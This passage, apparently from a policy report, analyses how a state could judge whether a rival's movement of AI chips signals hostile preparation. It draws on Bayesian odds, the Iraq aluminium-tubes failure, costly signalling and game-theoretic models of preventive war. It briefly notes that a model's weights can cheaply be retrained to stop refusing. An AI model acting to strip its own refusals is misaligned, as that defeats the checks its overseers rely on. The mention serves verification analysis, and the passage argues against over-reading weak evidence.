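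The calculation is quicker with odds. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 49, which is 4 chances in 53, or about 7.5%.

Suppose that B's central bank also starts moving its reserves out of A's reach, and that this would happen in 80% of hostile cases and 20% of innocent ones. If the two indicators are independent, A can multiply the odds by 4 again, which gives 16 to 49, or a probability of about 25%. Independent here means that, among hostile cases, those with officers are no more likely than the others to have the bank transfers, and the same is true among innocent cases.

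Many indicators are not independent. Suppose the second observation is that guards are at the gate. Guards, like officers, might appear at 80% of hostile sites and 20% of innocent ones, but the two usually appear together. If 95% of hostile sites with officers also have guards, compared with 90% of innocent sites with officers, seeing the guards has a likelihood ratio of only 95 ÷ 90, about 1.06. A's estimate rises from 7.5% to 7.9%. An analyst who treated the guards as independent evidence would report 25%.

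A may have only an informant's word that the officers are there. If the informant is right three times out of four, A would get a report of officers in 65% of hostile cases and 35% of innocent ones. The ratio falls below 2, and the estimate rises only to 3.7%.

Missing evidence also counts. If A would certainly have noticed any officers and saw none, it should divide the odds by 4, which would lower its estimate from 2% to about 0.5%.

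All these percentages are illustrative, because nobody has a record of past AI transfers and their true purposes from which to estimate them. The starting estimate is especially hard to defend, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Starting chance | After one indicator with a ratio of 4 | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

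Two analysts could agree about every piece of evidence and still report 3% and 80%, so A should not treat any of these figures as a measurement. The method is useful mainly because it makes analysts ask how often an innocent movement would look the same, which people hunting for a threat easily forget to do. It also helps them find out whether they disagree about the new evidence or started with different beliefs.

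### Ranking the indicators

No published study appears to rank the possible signs of a hostile transfer. The ranking below is based on how many of the innocent explanations in the first section could produce each sign.

| Indicator | Innocent ways it could arise | Value as evidence of hostile preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces on alert | An exercise, or fear of an attack by A | High, if no exercise or crisis explains it |
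| Military staff at the site | Supply, training or defensive work | Fairly high |
| Air defence | Protection of any valuable building | Modest |
| Refusal to explain | Business secrets, or no duty to answer | Low, unless B used to explain such moves |
| Checkpoint with data to resume training | Backup of an unfinished training run | Low |
| Dispersal over several sites | Fear of fire or missiles, or a shortage of power | Very low |
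| Secrecy | Fear of theft, sabotage or attack | Very low |

A military alert is useful evidence because it is expensive and disruptive, so governments seldom order one without a reason. If B's forces would be on alert in 30% of hostile cases and 1% of innocent ones, an alert would raise A's estimate of the probability of hostile preparation from 2% to 38%. The absence of an alert would lower it only to 1.4%, since a government can prepare for years before its forces have to be ready. An alert is much weaker evidence in a crisis, when B may be responding to A's own mobilisation.

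If a site has military staff, the movement is unlikely to be ordinary trade or smuggling, but it could still be for defensive work. Knowing which unit the staff come from would help A, because a site run by the army's pay office is less alarming than one run by the officers who choose targets for its missiles.

Air defence around a data centre has been a weaker sign of hostile preparation since the attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. Before then, few companies would have expected to see missiles guarding one. Air defence still suggests that B's government knows about the site and values it, which makes a private smuggler a less likely explanation.

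A checkpoint that includes what B needs to resume training is slightly reassuring about the near future, because B would need only the weights to use a finished model in an attack next month. A can infer little from it about B's plans after that.

B's refusal to explain a movement matters more if it is a change from past practice. A learns something if B has answered questions about its last five large movements and refuses to discuss the sixth, but B's silence is no more informative than usual if it has never answered such questions.

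A state that fears attack would use secrecy and dispersal even if it had no hostile plans. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller discusses how a state could discourage attacks on its AI projects, including by hiding facilities, hardening them and duplicating investments. He notes that most such protection adds little to a state's power to attack. An aggressor would want the same protection, because it would expect retaliation. Secrecy and dispersal are therefore common in hostile cases and in many innocent ones. They also share a cause, so A should not count them as two separate pieces of evidence.

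A's own threats can make secrecy even less informative. Suppose 90% of hostile movements are secret and, in calm times, 30% of innocent ones are too. Secrecy then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises A's estimate of the probability that a movement is hostile from 2% to about 6%. If A threatens to sabotage B's AI projects, as it would under the MAIM doctrine described in the first section, B will want to hide harmless projects as well. If 80% of innocent movements are then secret, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and secrecy raises the estimate only to about 2.2%.

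Most of A's evidence in the invented case is of this weak kind. A has seen chips leave for a site that B did not announce. It has no evidence of an alert or of military staff, so its estimate should stay close to where it started.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

American intelligence agencies failed to weigh a dual-use import properly before the Iraq war. The most detailed account is *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential commission's report (2005).

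In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. They obtained samples when another country seized a shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably for centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be casings for Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets.

In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint assessment, a National Intelligence Estimate, which treated Iraq's pursuit of the tubes as "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), a research group in Washington, roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority, with the Energy and State Departments dissenting. The Energy Department knew the most about centrifuges, but its vote counted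 the same as those of agencies that knew much less. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the department's analysts were effectively shut out of the process.

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. This was almost no evidence of a nuclear purpose, because Iraq's rocket tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy, so tubes bought for rockets would also have been usable in centrifuges. Many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency still took it as support for the nuclear explanation.

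The exact match with the rockets was much better evidence, and Iraq had declared those rockets to international inspectors in 1996. Suppose an analyst began 80% sure that the tubes were for centrifuges. If tubes bought for rockets would match the declared ones 95% of the time, and tubes bought for centrifuges only 5% of the time, the match should have reduced the analyst's confidence to about 17%. But the army's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

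The price and quantity of the tubes also suggested that they were for rockets. The Estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes without the strict tolerances that Iraq wanted. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this poor design to make one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. The department pointed out that no country trying to obtain a bomb had ever run that many.

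According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, the department's experts also argued that a real centrifuge programme would have sought hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts, and nobody had found signs that Iraq was seeking them. Iraq had looked for magnets and balancing machines, but these have other uses.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story" and counted it as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. Iraq would probably have given the same explanation whether or not it was true, so A should give such a statement a ratio close to 1.

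It also criticised the president's daily intelligence briefings, in which repeated reports on a subject gave an impression of growing confirmation even when they all came from one source. A can avoid this mistake by recording where each report originated and counting each source once.

The analysts' suspicion was understandable. In 1990 American intelligence had estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but inspectors discovered after the Gulf War that it had been much closer. The commission blamed the analysts for becoming so sure that Iraq was hiding weapons again that they demanded proof it had none, but not for starting with that theory. Even the Energy Department, which was right about the tubes, wrongly believed on other evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

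Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the international nuclear inspectors, said in March 2003 that there was no evidence Iraq intended the tubes for anything other than rockets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that month. Investigators later found no sign that Iraq had meant to use the tubes in centrifuges.

State A could easily repeat the first mistake by treating B's 20,000 chips as suspicious because they could run a military model, which any 20,000 chips of the same type could do. A should ask whether the new site looks more like B's known commercial data centres or its known military ones, just as the Energy Department compared the tubes with real rockets. If B's companies regularly move this many chips to get cheaper electricity, A needs to know that before it draws conclusions from the lorries.

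### Costly signals of peaceful intent

B may want to assure A that the movement is harmless, but a hostile government would give the same assurance. A costly signal, which is an action that requires some sacrifice, may be more believable than words alone.

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (introduced in the first section), Patell and Guest examine which costly signals could work. They write about American promises not to use powerful AI to dominate rivals, but their reasoning also applies to B. They distinguish four kinds of signal by when the state bears the cost and whether it can avoid it.

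| Kind of cost | When B pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | B dismantles some of its chips |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | B pays every year for foreign monitors |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | B makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | B deposits chips in another country |

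Sunk costs don't work in their model because an aggressive B would accept any cost that a restrained B would. Suppose a war would cost each side 10, dominating A would be worth 50 to an aggressive B and nothing to a restrained one, and A will attack unless B sends the signal. A restrained B would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive B would accept up to 60 because it would also keep its chance of dominance. A therefore can't tell from the signal which type of B it faces. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

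Tied hands can work in a different way, by giving even an aggressive B a reason to keep its promise. If B would lose 60 by breaking the promise and gain only 50 from dominance, it would keep it. A still wouldn't know which kind of government it faced, but it would have less need to know. A penalty that large is hard to find. Embarrassment at home and abroad probably isn't enough, especially if B's citizens like the idea of dominating A.

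Patell and Guest describe two reasons such signals may fail. The power-shift problem is that a signal has to remain convincing after B has become much stronger. Other countries may be able to punish B today, but B might no longer care about their trade or opinion if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. A sum that looks enormous now could also be trivial to B if AI had made it far richer.

The type-shift problem is that B's intentions can change. B may elect or appoint new leaders, or the present ones may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. A's spies could read the honest thoughts of every minister in B today and still not know how B would behave in five years. In the paper's model, even a small chance of such a change can persuade a rival to attack, if it expects domination to be far worse than war. (The next section, "How doubt can make striking first attractive", examines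 that choice.)

The two problems need different remedies. A larger penalty helps with a shift in power. Regular diplomacy helps a little with a shift in intentions because each meeting gives A fresh evidence, but that evidence is weak because a hostile state can easily give false assurances.

Reducible costs are among the more promising signals. B could keep some of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if B attacked anyone. A transfer of chips could therefore be a peaceful gesture, but B would have to announce it, because shipments to a foreign port would otherwise look like smuggling. At $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would be a $600 million deposit. That is probably far too little to restrain a government that hoped to dominate its rivals, and if B were strong enough, it might try to take the chips back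 by force.

B could also try to remove its own ability to attack, for example by using only models that refuse to help with an attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A would have to confirm that B's known models refuse and that B has no others. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing, so A would also have to check that B's copies hadn't changed. A could do this with the hashes described in the previous section, but only for the copies it knew about.

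Signalling can still help despite these problems, because A may need only a little reassurance. A would suffer only if an overwhelming advantage is possible, B is on course to get it, and B wants to use it against A. Suppose A puts the chance of the first at 50%, the chance of the second, given the first, at 40%, and the chance of the third, given both, at 10%. The combined chance is 2%. A signal that lowered the 10% to 5% would halve the combined chance to 1%, even though it proved nothing about B's intentions.

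The paper's result on sunk costs also assumes that both kinds of government lose the same amount by sending a signal, which isn't true of every signal. If the new site serves a bank, B gives up some privacy by letting A's engineers look around. If B is using the site to prepare an attack, the same visit could ruin the plan. An offer of access is therefore better evidence than a sacrifice of money (the later section "Notifying, inspecting and talking about transfers" covers how to arrange it). But B faces the dead zone here, because AI is so widely used that a visit might also expose B's business secrets and its defences. A peaceful government may therefore refuse too.

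In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out a related conflict. A state can reassure its rival by leaving its AI facilities exposed to attack, or discourage an attack by protecting them, but it cannot fully do both. If B puts air defences around the site, an attack is less likely to succeed, but B gives up one way of showing that it has nothing to fear from A.

### How closely evidence can establish intent

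Together, these methods can rule out many explanations for a movement, though none of them establishes intent. If heat from the new site shows that its chips are running, the site is not just a store of spare equipment. If army officers run the site, A can probably dismiss ordinary trade and smuggling. That leaves a secret state project or a military deployment, which may still be defensive. Hostile preparation would become much more likely if A then found that the officers came from a missile unit and that B's forces had gone on alert without an exercise or a crisis.

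A written order to attack would be better evidence still, but it could be a fake or one of the contingency plans that every general staff keeps. Before the Iraq war, American agencies received reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger, and later found that the reports were based on forged documents. An informant close to B's leader might not settle the matter either. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt work on weapons, and the commission thought that doubts would have remained even if American intelligence had reached one of those advisers.

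B may not have an intention for A to discover. Its leaders might want a powerful model first and decide later what to do with it, or its ministries might want the site for different reasons. Then even if B answered honestly, A would not learn how B will eventually use the site.

After the invasion, investigators in Iraq could search the factories, read the files and question the engineers who had ordered the tubes, but they still found details that didn't fit. Iraq had demanded unusually precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder ones from its own factories for the same rockets. The investigators attributed this mainly to inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors, and concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

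## How doubt can make striking first attractive

A cannot decide what to do from an estimate of B's purpose alone, even a careful one. If army officers took over the new site, the chance of hostile preparation would be 7.5% by the calculation in the previous section. A could reasonably ignore a risk of that size or attack because of it, depending on what else it believes. Theorists have studied such choices since the 1950s, but usually about nuclear weapons, so applying their work to a shipment of AI chips requires inference.

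### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. A later version of the paper, in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

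In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or an accident. If that chance is 20% for B, waiting is worth 0.7 to A on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so A waits. At 50%, the two choices are equal. At 60%, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so A attacks, and B, who can work this out, attacks too.

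Schelling found that mutual suspicion added nothing to this. Calm players who know the risks don't reason their way into a war step by step. If either chance is above 50%, war is certain. If both are below 50%, both players can see that neither has a reason to strike, so each stops worrying about what the other thinks.

If two rival states each become more likely to attack as they grow more afraid, each one's fear feeds the other's. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4%. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20%. If each adds all of the other's chance, both keep rising until one side attacks.

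Schelling showed that even a rational government can behave like this if it relies on an imperfect warning system. A government that fears an attack will demand less proof before it responds. It then misses fewer real attacks but reacts to more false alarms, which gives its rival a good reason to demand less proof too. State A's satellites and informants are such a warning system. If A became more willing to treat a backup site as a threat, B would have more to fear from A even though B had done nothing new.

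### The security dilemma

A rivalry can also become dangerous slowly. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained that a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in reply. He thought the danger greatest when attackers have the advantage over defenders and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies Jervis's analysis to AI.

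AI chips meet the condition about telling weapons apart, as the previous section explained. Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attackers. Rendall and colleagues cite some who worry that it could help to invent biological weapons or build a perfect missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome.

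Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between developing advanced AI at a normal pace and rushing it with less attention to safety. Both rush if the advantage of being first seems larger than the risks, even when both would be better off if neither rushed. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models competition between the United States and China and finds that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes it even less stable.

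### War without any doubt

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Two states that could foresee the result of a war should be able to agree on roughly the division it would produce and avoid the losses. They may fail because each has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff. They may also fail because a state may be unable to guarantee that it will keep an agreement later, which can cause a war even if neither side has private information.

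Suppose A and B share an income of 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war would cost each of them 10. If they fight now, A has an 80% chance of winning both years' income, so war is worth an average of 150 to A and 30 to B after costs. Next year B will be stronger, and A's chance of winning will be only 30%.

B could offer A everything this year and 60 next year. A would get 160 and B 40, which is better than war for both. But next year B could expect 60 from fighting, so it would no longer accept the 40 it had agreed to. A can therefore count on at most 40 next year, or 140 in total. War now is worth 150 to A, so it attacks.

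Like the declining states Fearon describes, A fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism lies behind several apparently different causes of war. When the shift in power is large and rapid, the rising state can't hand over enough now to make up for what it will take later. If A's chance of winning fell only to 60%, B could credibly promise to leave it 70 next year, and A would prefer peace.

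Verification would not prevent this kind of war. If State A learned for certain that State B's new site would make B dominant within a year, A would have a stronger reason to attack than it has now.

### Attacking a suspected weapons programme

States seldom know exactly when power will shift. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models the timing as random. State A has a new military technology that State B lacks. In each round, one state proposes a division of what they are disputing, and the other accepts, refuses or goes to war. If there is no war, B has some chance of acquiring the technology before the next round.

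A attacks if the coming shift is large enough and likely enough. Suppose A would win a war 90% of the time now and 50% of the time once B had the technology. War would cost each side 5% of the disputed stake in every round, and both sides value the next round at 90% of the present one. By Bas and Coe's formula, A attacks if B's chance of success in each round is above about 5.6%. If B's success would leave A with a 70% chance of winning, that threshold rises to about 17%. If B's success would leave A with an 80% chance, A never attacks, because the advantage A would protect is no larger than the cost of the war.

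If B's chance of success grows over time, A may put off war until B seems close to succeeding, which gives B a reason to hide its progress. If A can see all of that progress, it knows when B is about to succeed and has the strongest reason to attack then. If A can see none of it, A has to treat success as possible in any of many years, and no single year may seem urgent. B may then succeed earlier than A expects, as the Soviet Union surprised Washington by testing an atomic bomb in 1949.

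In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), B also decides whether to invest in a weapons programme, and A gets imperfect reports on its progress. Without a deal, A waits to attack until B appears close to success. Some of its attacks are mistakes, because a report can make a stalled programme look nearly finished. Bas and Coe prove that in their model no war occurs once B has the weapon. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, they also conclude that better monitoring can encourage states to seek nuclear weapons.

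*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) makes a stronger case for better intelligence. In its model, B decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power. A may or may not detect the investment, and then decides whether to attack. If A can always detect it, B doesn't invest because it knows A would attack, and there is no war. If A can miss it, B may be tempted to finish a weapon before A finds out. A may therefore attack without conclusive evidence, even when B has built nothing.

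In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), B decides whether to build a bomb and whether to admit inspectors, which would let it prove its innocence. Only B knows how much an inspection would harm it. If B refuses, A receives a "bomb" or "no bomb" signal from its intelligence system, which is sometimes wrong, and then decides whether to attack.

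A is more aggressive when its intelligence is worse. Suppose A is willing to attack only if the chance of a bomb is at least 50%. If A's intelligence system is right 90% of the time, B will seldom risk building. If B builds in 10% of the cases where it refuses inspection, half of all "bomb" reports are false alarms, so A hesitates even after a "bomb" report. If the system is right only 60% of the time, B can risk building more often. If it builds in 60% of the cases where it refuses inspection, half of all "no bomb" reports are wrong, so A may attack even after a "no bomb" report.

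This leads to what Jelnov and colleagues call a tragic outcome. B builds nothing and refuses inspection, A's intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb, and A attacks anyway. In a follow-up, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), an unarmed B may want to be attacked in order to win support at home and abroad.

*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a state, B, that can jam its rival A's intelligence when B is building a bomb. Better jamming makes B worse off, because A has less trust in reports that B is not building a bomb and attacks more readily. B would be better off giving up jamming if it could prove that it had done so.

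Concealment therefore helps B in Bas and Coe's 2012 model and harms it in this one, because the models differ in what A already knows. Bas and Coe assume A knows that B has a programme, so better intelligence mainly shows A when to attack. In the other models, A doesn't know whether B has a weapon, so better intelligence can discourage B from building one or clear B of suspicion.

The invented case is closer to the models in which A is unsure whether a threat exists. Good intelligence about the new site would probably make war less likely, unless it showed that B was about to succeed. B could benefit from being watched if it had nothing to hide. In a passage reproduced in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, Schelling recalls the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might give foreign spies immunity, since only they could convince its enemy that it was not planning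 a surprise attack.

Uncertainty can also make war less likely, because a government that isn't sure it is falling behind has less reason to start one. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It concludes that earlier models predicted too many wars because they assumed states could foresee those shifts.

### A threshold for striking

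Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out how likely an attack must seem before a government would prefer to strike first. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he called this probability the "critical risk". It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck, both measured against peace. If a state would lose 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck, its critical risk is 60%. If its rival's forces were so exposed that it would lose only 20 by striking first, its critical risk would be 20%, and a much weaker warning could set off a war.

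A simpler rule suits the invented case. It is an adaptation of Schelling's and Ellsberg's conditions and appears in neither work. It uses four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that B's movement is hostile preparation
- *s*, the chance that a strike would stop it
- *D*, the loss A would avoid by stopping it
- *K*, the cost to A of striking, whether or not B was hostile

If A waits, its expected loss is *q* × *D*. If A strikes, it pays *K* for certain and still suffers *D* when B is hostile and the strike fails, so its expected loss is *K* + *q* × (1 − *s*) × *D*. Striking is the better choice when

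*q* × *s* × *D* > *K*, or equivalently *q* > *K* ÷ (*s* × *D*).

Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of working, and that A would lose 20 by striking and 100 from hostile preparation. The threshold is 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 40%. If A would lose 1,000 from the preparation, the threshold is 4%.

A's estimate of 7.5% lies between the two. When *D* is 100, a strike would prevent a loss of 3.75 on average but cause a loss of 20. When *D* is 1,000, it would prevent a loss of 37.5 on average and still cause a loss of 20. Two ministers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about bombing the site, because one thinks A could lose some export markets to B's models and the other thinks A could lose its independence.

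Beliefs about the stakes can therefore matter more than the evidence. The officers' arrival multiplied the odds of hostile preparation by four, but raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 cuts the threshold to a tenth. If *D* is above 2,000, the threshold falls below 2%, which was A's estimate before it learned about the officers. A government with that view of AI would have to attack after every similar movement of chips, including the great majority that are innocent.

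### Waiting for better evidence

A could also wait and find out more. With *D* at 1,000 and *q* at 7.5%, striking now has an expected loss of 57.5. If A could learn B's purpose first and strike only if it was hostile, the expected loss would fall to 39, because A would avoid a loss of 20 in the 92.5% of cases in which B is innocent. A check that gave the right answer nine times out of ten would still reduce the expected loss to about 44.

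If B uses the time to protect the site, waiting makes a later strike less likely to work. With a perfect check, A should wait as long as a later strike would still have more than about a 25% chance of working, half of today's chance. At a *D* of 10,000, however, the chance would have to stay above 47.5%. A government that believes everything is at stake will feel that it can hardly wait a week, even though the evidence is the same.

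President Kennedy faced such a deadline in October 1962, after an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites being built in Cuba. Several of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready, but the air force could not promise to destroy them all. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead. The blockade did not remove the missiles already on the island, but it gave the two governments time to negotiate. Less than two weeks after Kennedy first saw the photographs, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

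In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Ellsberg had warned in 1960 about basing such missiles in Europe. They were easy to destroy on the ground, so they would hardly deter a planned Soviet attack. But they were useful for an American first strike and gave Moscow more reason to fear one.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The crisis also shows how badly a government can misjudge the danger of striking. Washington didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. State A would also find it harder than Kennedy did to identify the threat, because his analysts could recognise a missile in a photograph.

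### The dispersal spiral

AI adds its own difficulty because of the threshold and because chips can be moved and checkpoints copied. If B fears that A will bomb its data centre, it can send some of the chips elsewhere and copy the checkpoint. A then sees chips going to an unannounced site, as it would if B were preparing something hostile. If A responds with threats, B has more reason to spread out its equipment.

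Dispersal also makes a strike less useful. Suppose A has a 50% chance of destroying each site, the attempts are independent, and any surviving site would be enough for B to carry out its plan. With *K* still at 20, the thresholds are:

| Sites | Chance of destroying them all | Threshold if *D* is 100 | Threshold if *D* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 4% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | A never strikes | 16% |

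With *D* at 1,000 and an estimate of 7.5%, A would strike a single site but not a pair, so B will be safer once its second site is ready. While the lorries are still on the road, however, A has a reason to attack before the second site is finished. A strike today would leave A better off by 17.5 on average than doing nothing, while a strike in a month would leave it slightly worse off.

This danger is greater for chips than for checkpoints. B needs about five weeks to move 20,000 chips, and A can watch it happen. B can copy the weights in half an hour, too quickly for A to react even if it noticed. A also can't count the copies, so it should already allow for one it doesn't know about. If A thinks there is an even chance that B has a hidden copy and enough chips to use it, the chance that a strike on the known site would work falls from 50% to 25%, as it would if B had a second site.

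A strike could still help A if a checkpoint survived, because B would need chips to run the model at scale. Destroying 20,000 of them might delay B by a year. But then *D* should be only the value of that delay. If a year were worth 200 to A, the threshold would be 20%, and an estimate of 7.5% would be far too low to justify an attack.

Schelling similarly noticed that an agreement leaving both sides with very few missiles can be more dangerous than one that allows more, because enough of a country's missiles must be able to survive a surprise attack to discourage one. He also compared rivals to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. By that logic, A might be safer if B's backup were already well protected. But protecting missiles in a silo mainly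 preserves B's ability to retaliate, while protecting a data centre would preserve a hostile project just as well as a harmless one.

### Retaliation and bad estimates

The easiest mistake in using the threshold is to count only the price of the bombs in *K*. If B has nuclear weapons, A must also count the chance that B uses them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that B would respond with a nuclear attack, causing A a loss of 1,000. This adds 20 to *K* and raises the threshold from 4% to 8%, which is above A's estimate and so reverses the decision. The same risk would make little difference to a government that put *D* at 10,000.

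If B was innocent, a strike could also lead its next government to build the military model that A had feared. If the chance of this were 5%, and A again lost 1,000, A's expected loss from striking would rise by about 46, which is more than the 37.5 that the strike was supposed to save.

*D* is the hardest number to estimate and the easiest to inflate. It should be the loss A would expect if B was hostile and A did nothing, allowing for the fact that hostile projects often fail. If A would lose 1,000 from B's success but B has only a 10% chance of succeeding, *D* is 100 and the threshold is back at 40%. A minister who uses the worst outcome as *D* will recommend taking ten times as much risk as the argument supports.

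A small chance of very great harm can also dominate the average. Suppose A is 90% sure that B's hostile preparation would do it 100 units of harm and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would do 10,000. The average is 1,090, and the threshold is 3.7%. Nearly all of that average comes from the outcome A considers unlikely, and A has no past cases against which to check either the 10% or the 10,000. Some analysts would accept the result because they think a one-in-ten chance of ruin deserves this much weight, but the same reasoning would let anyone justify a war by describing a great enough harm from AI.

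A strike may also be least likely to work when B is hostile, because a government planning an attack has more reason than an ordinary company to protect its site and hide spare copies. For example, if A could destroy 60% of innocent sites but only 20% of hostile ones, it should use 20% in the formula, which raises the threshold from 4% to 10% when *D* is 1,000.

Finally, the formula compares only striking and waiting, but A has other choices. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state that isn't sure of its rival's intentions adopts limited containment. This reduces what a hostile rival can gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. The declining state then no longer needs a preventive war, even if the shift in power is large. State A could, for instance, stop its own companies from selling B more chips while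 it waited to see whether B would explain the new site.

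## How likely an attack over AI is on present evidence

The threshold in the previous section shows when a strike would look worthwhile to a government, but not whether any government is close to that point. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's data centre to stop the rival from developing AI, so estimates of the risk rest on political analysis, war games and attacks that governments made for other reasons.

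### RAND's study of preventive attack

The most direct study is the one by Burdette and Demelash, two RAND researchers who asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to preventive war. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, lists the four variables in their framework:

1. what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
2. how well the available ways of preventing it would work
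3. what those ways would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The first three correspond roughly to *D*, *s* and *K* in the previous section. The fourth matters because a government that expects to fight anyway loses less by striking now. Suppose *K* is 20, *s* is 50% and *D* is 1,000, so State A's threshold is 4%. If A thinks there is an even chance that it will lose the same 20 in a later war with B, it loses only about 10 more by striking now than by waiting, and the threshold falls to 2%.

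Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The risk is still not negligible, since even a 1% chance each year would add up to almost 10% over a decade.

They also found that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Their four variables suggest why. A state that already has AGI knows from experience what AGI can do, so it can judge what it would lose if a rival caught up. It might also use AGI to plan the attack or break into the rival's computers, which would reduce its losses and make success more likely. A state without AGI would have to attack the stronger side based on a forecast. But a state with a monopoly may have gentler ways to keep it, such as refusing to sell chips.

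*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, reaches the same conclusions as the working paper but compares preventive "attacks" instead of preventive wars. The change matters because a state can bomb one building, or disable it with a cyberattack, without starting a war. The later version still describes only war as unlikely, so a limited attack could be considerably more likely.

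The study, as quoted in Import AI, puts the odds of an attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first state to get AGI will stay ahead. Import AI points out that experts who convince governments of AI's power may therefore make an attack more likely.

There are good arguments against expecting such an advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people easily overstate how much AGI would help the first army to use it, because enemies adapt and even a perfect intelligence would face the usual obstacles to winning a major war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, so even a very advanced AI would struggle to disarm the country before anyone there noticed.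 If leaders accept these arguments, they will fear a rival's lead less and have less reason to attack.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, but might also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they don't know.

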